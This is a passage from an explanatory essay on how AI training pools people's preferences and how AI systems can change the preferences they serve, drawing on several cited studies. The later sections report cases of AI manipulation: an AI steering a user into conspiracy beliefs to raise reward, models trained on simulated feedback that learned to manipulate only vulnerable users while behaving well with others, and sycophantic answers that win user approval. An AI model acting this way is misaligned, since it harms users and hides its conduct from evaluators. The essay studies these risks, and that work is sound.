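| Users who prefer medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, and no group likes them very much, but training favours them because they win slightly more often than the others. For example, two of the three groups usually choose them over long summaries, and the third group's strong preference for long ones counts for little more than a mild preference would.

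The Borda count also depends on which alternatives developers include. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half of the users give three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, and it ranks above the first when the third makes up 2 per cent of the answers that developers sample for comparison. When the third makes up 4 per cent, the first ranks above the second, although nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data would not help, because the result depends on the mix of answers, not the number of choices people make.

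Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The third answer on the scale had the highest Borda count, although it was the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda winner.

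In 306 of 1,519 Pew questions (20 per cent), changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change the top answer. But the study's estimates of average utility rest on an assumption like the one they were meant to test. Pew asked people to pick an answer but not to say how strongly they favoured it, so the researchers inferred strength from how popular each answer was within a group.

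Like majority votes, pooled choices can form cycles, and no set of rewards fits a cycle. If *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, each two-thirds of the time, each result requires a reward gap of 0.69, but rewards can't fall by 0.69 three times and return to where they started. Dong, Yu and Poupart show that a more detailed reward model can worsen this problem, because it distinguishes between more answers and so exposes more cycles. In their tests, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a model with an intermediate level of detail often had the lowest total error.

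### How much average utility training can lose

The loss in the summary example is small, since medium summaries are only a quarter worse than the best. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss can get under several training methods. It measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. If distortion is 2, people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

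The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in utility between two options multiplied by a number β. This number is the same for everyone, and a higher β means more consistent choices. The table gives the results for large values of β and an unlimited number of choices.

| Method | Distortion if the model may give any answer | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
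|---|---|---|
| Any method that gets one choice from each person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |

Nash learning trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model. Suppose people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite only 1 per cent of the time, which makes β about 4.6. Nash learning then has a distortion of about 2.34, so it always achieves at least 43 per cent of the best average utility. If RLHF may choose any answer, it is guaranteed only 18 per cent under the exact formula behind the upper bound in the table.

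Some loss is unavoidable because very different preferences can produce the same choices. Suppose 19 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.1 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. With β at 4.6, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others. The data look like coin tosses, so no method could use them to identify the special answer, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

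The exponential loss arises when developers compare answers that the model would rarely give. Suppose most comparisons involve answer *c*, but the original model almost never gives it. In practice, training can then only choose between *a* and *b*.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
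| Chance of beating c | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

Answer *a* is five times as good as *b* on average. But *b* does slightly better against *c*, because the few people who like *b* choose it almost every time. Comparisons with *c* make up most of the data, so *b* gets the higher reward and training favours it. The gap between *a* and *b* can grow exponentially as β rises.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers in the data and those the original model gives. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to β times *B*, where *B* is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the data and how often the model gives it. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other,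 *B* is about 3. If there is no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by asking people to compare answers that the model itself produced.

These are worst cases, and a typical loss may be much smaller. But both papers also assume that everyone's utility is on a shared scale. If Ana gets more happiness than Ben from an answer that each of them rates at 1, or if Ben's choices are noisier than hers, the average in these papers is not average happiness. A method with a distortion of 1 could then maximise the papers' average without maximising happiness.

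### Asking how much better an answer is

Developers could ask labellers how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices alone are not enough to find the best model, even for one person. Suppose one model gives better answers to two questions, and each improvement is worth 0.2 to Ana. Another model corrects a medical error on a third question, which is worth 100 to her. Developers would learn from her choices only that she prefers the first model's answers on two of the three questions.

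The proof uses the mathematics of state-dependent utility, with questions in place of states of the world. Ana's choices between two answers to a question show which is better, but not how much that question matters compared with others. Similarly, her purchases while ill did not show how much a euro was worth to her then compared with when she was well.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. The payments were hypothetical. The labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs, taken from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They reported that naming a sum made each judgement about 6 to 10 per cent slower. One labeller assigned a value of 6.34 to replacing an answer containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures.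 A more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than a casual one.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained models on these sums and compared them with models trained by DPO on choices alone. The models trained on sums had a 56 per cent smaller squared error when predicting labellers' sums for new pairs. This shows that the sums contain information that choices do not, but the test favoured these models because only they had been trained on any sums.

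A more direct test used pairs of simplified models that differed on only three questions, so that labellers could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on sums selected a preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for DPO. When the researchers trained full language models, both methods matched labellers' choices on new pairs 51 to 52 per cent of the time. But when they gave more weight to pairs where more money was at stake, the model trained on sums scored 57 per cent and the DPO model 53 per cent. The DPO model did better on style. So training on sums seems to shift a model towards the improvements people value most, without making it match their choices more often.

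To combine the five labellers' answers, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's sums by that person's standard deviation, as in variance normalisation. This stops richer labellers from counting for more, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to optimise "a single preference, the developer's", and they use labellers to measure it. Because they do not aim to add up people's preferences, they can treat differences between labellers' scales as errors to remove. An AI that maximises people's total happiness would need to know which of those differences are real.

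### Training for the worst-off group

Adding up rewards lets a large group outweigh a small one. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that developers sort labellers into groups, fit a reward model to each, and train the AI to maximise the reward of the group with the lowest reward. This maximin rule requires comparing levels of utility between groups, but people's choices between answers don't show how those levels compare.

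Poddar, Wan and colleagues point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a person's choices as well as rewards of 50 and 0, because only the gap matters. In the summary example, maximin selects medium summaries because they give every group a reward of at least 1. But if we add 5 to all the rewards of users who prefer short or medium summaries, maximin selects long ones, whose lowest reward is now 4. Both sets of rewards predict the same choices, so no data could show which to use.

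Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of groups' rewards ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits people's choices. This rules out maximin and the Nash product. They recommend equal weights, but they call the choice of weights a social and political decision and accept that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

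A designer can make maximin usable by choosing a zero point for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's zero at the utility they would get if the AI chose between two options at random, and can then require that nobody falls below it. This rule needs no common unit, because multiplying a person's scale by a positive number doesn't change whether they are above or below their own zero. Raising the lowest utility as high as possible does need a common unit, and so does picking the option with the highest total among those that leave nobody below zero.

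One study tested several rules for combining people's preferences, using data from 2,387 people who had compared answers by language models. It estimated each person's utilities from their own choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Both maximising total utility and ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum utility prevented this but lowered average utility, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

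Wojtowicz and colleagues also studied people's views on who should receive donated kidneys, where food charities should send donations, and whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. On kidneys and food, people disagreed less about which option was better than about how much better it was. Differences in how much better are the hardest to interpret, because people with strong views get the same fitted utilities as people who answer very consistently. The total for these groups may therefore depend heavily on who answered most carefully.

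### What Nash learning needs

Nash learning uses only how often each answer beats each of the others, not rewards. It can therefore handle cycles, and adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't affect it. It can choose an answer without a common unit of utility, but Gölz and colleagues' guarantee about average utility requires one, and holds only if everyone has the same β. Noise in people's choices still affects their influence. When Ana prefers detailed answers by 2 and Ben prefers brief ones by 3 but chooses less consistently, detailed answers win 53 per cent of the time, so Nash learning selects them.

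A model that wins half of all comparisons can still leave many people dissatisfied. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that Nash learning may settle on a single answer that a majority prefers. If 51 per cent of users like one answer best, the model can give that answer every time, whatever the other 49 per cent want. Asking it for more answers would only produce copies of the same one.

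Cai and Zheng propose training a model to give several different answers and letting each user choose. With *k* answers, their method guarantees a user at least a k/(k + 1) chance of finding one as good as a rival model's single answer. That is 75 per cent for three answers and 90 per cent for nine, and they prove that no method can guarantee more. This works well for summaries, since Ana can take the long one and Ben the short one without anyone comparing their utilities. It is less useful when one decision applies to everyone, such as where a city puts its new library.

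### A reward model for each person

Russell's idea of a separate preference model for each person also avoids comparing people, as long as each answer affects only the person who asked for it. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences on three datasets. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36 per cent. A pooled reward model failed to learn the preferences of one simulated user who agreed with the majority only a third of the time, but a model trained on that user's choices alone succeeded.

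Personal models helped less when people mostly agreed. In a dataset of summaries judged by five real people, each person agreed with the majority at least 81 per cent of the time, and most methods did about equally well. Training a model to please one user can also undo some of what developers trained it to do for everybody. On the two datasets with strong disagreement, both of them simulated, scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 per cent.

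Poddar and colleagues' method uses only a few choices from a new user to estimate what kind of person is asking, then predicts rewards for someone like that. In their tests on language models, it predicted preferences 10 to 25 per cent better than earlier methods. However, they found that the rewards were on very different scales for different users and said that such rewards "cannot be directly compared". They therefore replaced each reward with the chance that the user would prefer that answer to the others in the data, so that every score lies between 0 and 1.

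This makes training more stable, and it does no harm if the AI serves each user separately. But if an AI added up the scores to make a decision for several people, it would again treat more consistent choices as stronger preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a true gap of 2 between two options, but Ana's noise is 1 and Ben's is 2. Ana's scores are 0.88 and 0.12, and Ben's are 0.73 and 0.27. If they wanted opposite things, her preference would count about 1.6 times as much as his.

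## When the AI can change the people whose happiness it counts

The training methods in the previous section are all meant to measure preferences that people already have. But an AI that talks to Ben every day can also change what he wants. If Ben longs to travel, an AI that maximises his future satisfaction can help him pay for trips, or it can persuade him that he would rather stay at home. Persuasion may be cheaper, and if it works, he will be just as satisfied.

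Whenever people's preferences change, an AI has to decide which ones to serve. If its own actions cause the change, its objective also rewards some changes more than others. In the formula for the total, uᵢ(a, s, t) depends on the action *a*, so a rise in Ben's utility counts the same whether the AI gives him what he wants or changes his preferences to fit what he already has.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel content, which might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

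### A reward function that can change

AI researchers often describe decisions over time with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, add the person's mental state, θ. It covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model has two main parts:

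- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that someone in mental state θ gives to action *a* when it takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to world state *s′* and mental state θ′.

Reward here means utility in the sense of satisfied preference. A single step can have several rewards because people in one mental state can judge what happens to them in another. For example, a sober person can object to being served the drinks they would ask for when drunk.

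On this definition, the AI influences a person if their mental states develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. This includes accidental effects and good ones, such as those of a patient tutor. The definition also requires us to say what doing nothing means, which is hard in the case of a news feed because it has to show something.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

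In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if it shows him the theories, and returns to or remains his original self if it does nothing. Each version of Bob has a view about both actions.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from Bob's original self | 10 | −100 |
| Reward from Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

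Suppose the AI adds up real-time reward, scoring each step by Bob's mental state at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob's original self judges it, and every later one scores +100.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two mental states where the person can't return to the first. If influencing the person leads to a higher average reward in the long run, an AI that adds up real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will do so, even if the advantage is small. For example, if Bob the conspiracy theorist gave each theory a reward of only 11, influencing him would still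 produce a higher total reward after 112 steps.

An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences judges every step as he would have at the start, so it does nothing. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then lost interest by chance, it would draw him back in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because Bob will keep asking for more conspiracy theories as long as the AI keeps him interested in them.

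The real-time total also depends on how we scale the rewards of Bob's two selves relative to each other. If we multiply all of his original self's rewards by 10, doing nothing adds 100 a step and the first conspiracy theory takes 1,000 off the total. Later theories still add only 100 each, so influencing Bob never catches up with doing nothing, even though neither self's preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that adding up real-time reward assumes we can compare a person's different selves. Bob's original self could protect himself by exaggerating how bad the change would be, but the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate too.

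### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change. The table assumes that Bob starts as his original self and that the AI plans at least three steps ahead unless its objective prevents this.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Choice for Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence | The AI makes people easier to satisfy |
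| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Influence | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | The AI locks in old preferences and may make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Do nothing | The AI cannot help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
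| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how preferences develop | Do nothing | The AI can do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | The AI ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Designers must choose, and the AI may still change the person into someone else |
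| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Do nothing | Often no other plan passes |

Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but three of the objectives that lead an AI to do nothing in his case fail in an example based on Parfit's poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, though he would hate a poet's life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though its reward under his new preferences is −10 per step. An AI that uses the preferences he would have had without its influence does the same, because he would have kept his ambition. A myopic AI also makes the first push, because it considers only what he wants now.

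Myopic systems also favour clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people trust the system less tomorrow. Planning further ahead lets a system account for this loss of trust, which Carroll and colleagues note was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. But longer planning also makes it worthwhile to influence someone like Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be of much use.

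### Does the finding depend on the examples?

Carroll and colleagues chose the rewards in their examples because they seemed plausible, and did not measure them. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The two most cautious objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, do rather well. The researchers rate none of these objectives' choices in the five worked examples as clearly undesirable.

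*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the complaint about caution further. It objects that doing nothing always satisfies the requirement that no self be worse off than if the AI did nothing, and concludes that such caution becomes trivial without a standard for judging changes in preference. That goes too far, because ParetoUD also requires the AI to choose a better plan if every self would accept it. For example, if Ana wants to learn Spanish and would be glad afterwards that she had, the AI can teach her.

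However, the rule gives a veto to every self the AI could create. If the AI could also turn Ana into someone who despised Spanish, that possible Ana could block the lessons, even if the AI did not intend to create her. Designers would need to exclude such selves, so they would have to judge which changes are legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues also give an argument that applies to more than these eight objectives. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she assigns a reward of −100 to being nudged and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised, she assigns 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. Bob's rewards are the same. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any objective that uses only the rewards and the effects of each action must treat them alike.

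Someone who thinks the AI should respect Diana's wish to be left alone can accept this result. For everyone else, the AI needs to know more about the two cases, such as what people think of being changed. Diana could tell her trainer in the morning to ignore her excuses in the evening, much as Strotz spread his salary over the year. This helps, but it doesn't settle whether the morning instruction should still hold if she withdraws it in the evening, as Alice does when she asks for fast food.

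### Would endorsement after reflection help?

An AI could count only the changes that people would endorse after thinking about them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in preference, which an AI should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. The paper suggests that people's later decisions may deserve more weight if those decisions reflect careful thought about all the information.

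Reflection could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that the rewards leave out. If a friend showed Bob the evidence against his theories and explained that the AI had promoted those theories because they made him easier to satisfy, he might wish it had left him alone. Diana could learn exactly why her trainer nudged her and still be glad it did.

But asking people whether they regret a change is not enough, because they can more easily recognise that words are not their own than that a belief they now hold is false. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In about 50 cases, users adopted elaborate false beliefs that the AI had supported, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them kept these beliefs. By contrast, people who had sent relatives or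 partners messages written by the AI often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would want if they were fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues answer that nobody can reach such a state, so the AI would have to guess what people would want in it. Full information may also not settle what a person would want, as with Paul the artist and Paul the banker. And if the AI runs the reflection, it can choose which information to present and lead people to approve of what it has already done. Reflection is a better safeguard when the information comes from someone who does not benefit from that approval.

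### A month of talking to an AI

Experiments have begun to measure how much ordinary use of AI changes what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, the 981 people in the final analysis said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both.

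| Topic of conversation | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the personal conversations caused the shift towards AI, but some of the shift may have come from learning rather than from a change in values. In laboratory experiments by the same researchers, people rated an AI as more supportive after a five-minute conversation than they had expected. Someone who discovers that an AI is a good listener has corrected a belief, and most of us would call that legitimate. The falling interest in talking to humans is harder to describe as a corrected belief, since most of these people had spent the month talking to an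 AI and had learned nothing new about their friends.

The study recorded what people said they would choose, but not whom they actually turned to. Some of the 2,539 people who began the study dropped out, and those who disliked daily conversations with a chatbot may have been more likely to do so.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that people like is also good for them. They altered a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

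After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. A developer who looked only at first conversations would greatly overestimate how much people would value warmth a month later.

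Although the appeal of the warmer versions faded, people became more attached to them. Across the month, people with a warmer version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those with a colder one, and at the end they were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Overall, 23 per cent of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. Using a warmer version instead of a colder one led to this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 users.

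Warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or on their loneliness and social connections. But people felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to a warmer version than after a colder one, though this benefit shrank over time. An AI that added up people's moods after each conversation would therefore favour warmth, while one that asked about their wellbeing at the end of the month would have no reason to. Neither measure would directly record the growing attachment.

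### Approval and long-term interests

People also tend to choose an AI that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their chosen AI understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

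Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

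These ratings do not prove that users preferred the risky answers, because nobody saw how the same users would have rated safer ones. People who seek relationship advice may also rate answers differently from other users, although the pattern held across subjects. Still, training an AI to get a thumbs-up would do little to discourage such answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from groups of increasing size. Selecting from larger groups did little to raise or lower how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement.

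The evidence on social media feeds in these debates is weaker. Russell said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that algorithms designed to maximise clicks had learned to push people towards extremes, where their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive is real, because a system that maximises clicks over time is in effect adding up real-time reward. But Russell was offering an explanation without reporting an experiment to test it, and a feed can also show people more extreme material because they already want it.

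Developers can use written guidelines to ask for behaviour that ratings do not reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that because preferences change, a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than try to match its user's preferences. OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidelines for their models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, plays a central part in training and is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, though Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always behave as it describes.

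The people who write guidelines of this kind decide which influence is acceptable, instead of leaving that to a formula. This makes the decision easier to inspect and criticise. It also means that a company's view of what is good for people can shape millions of conversations, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want others to have a say in the standards.

### When some people are easier to change

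Bob's story involves only one person, but an AI that serves many people can raise the total by changing whoever is easiest to change. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Such behaviour is hard to catch, since a test on 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable ones.

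Influence of this kind makes comparisons between people misleading. Suppose an AI has €100 to divide between Ana and Ben. Each wants €100, and each person's satisfaction rises in proportion to the share they get of the amount they want, from 0 for none of it to 10 for all of it or more. For €5, the AI can persuade Ben, who trusts it and has few other people to ask, to want only €15, but it cannot persuade Ana.

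| | Ana receives | Ben receives | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction | Total | Total by their original wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | €50 | €50 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben persuaded | €80 | €15 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 9.5 |

An AI that maximises total satisfaction will persuade Ben. He then appears better served than Ana, although he has received less than a fifth as much as she has. Judged by what they originally wanted, the two together are slightly worse off than if the AI had left him alone.

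Maximin, which gives priority to the worst-off person, does not protect Ben. After persuading him, an AI following this rule would give him only about €12 and Ana about €83, because each would then have a satisfaction of 8.3. Equal weights do not protect him either, since the AI already counts his satisfaction as much as Ana's.

Ben may really be as happy with €15 as he would have been with €100, or the AI may only have changed what he means by a rating of 10. An AI that learns from his answers gains just as much either way, so it has no incentive to find out which it has done.

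Designers could require the AI to use the preferences people had before they met it. This would protect Ben, whose original wants were the same as Ana's. It would do less for people like the widows near Calcutta, because an AI that served their initial preferences could make the effects of their deprivation permanent. Designers can also have the AI report both what each person receives, such as money, care and time with other people, and how satisfied they are. If Ben's satisfaction rises while his share falls, someone other than the AI should find out why.
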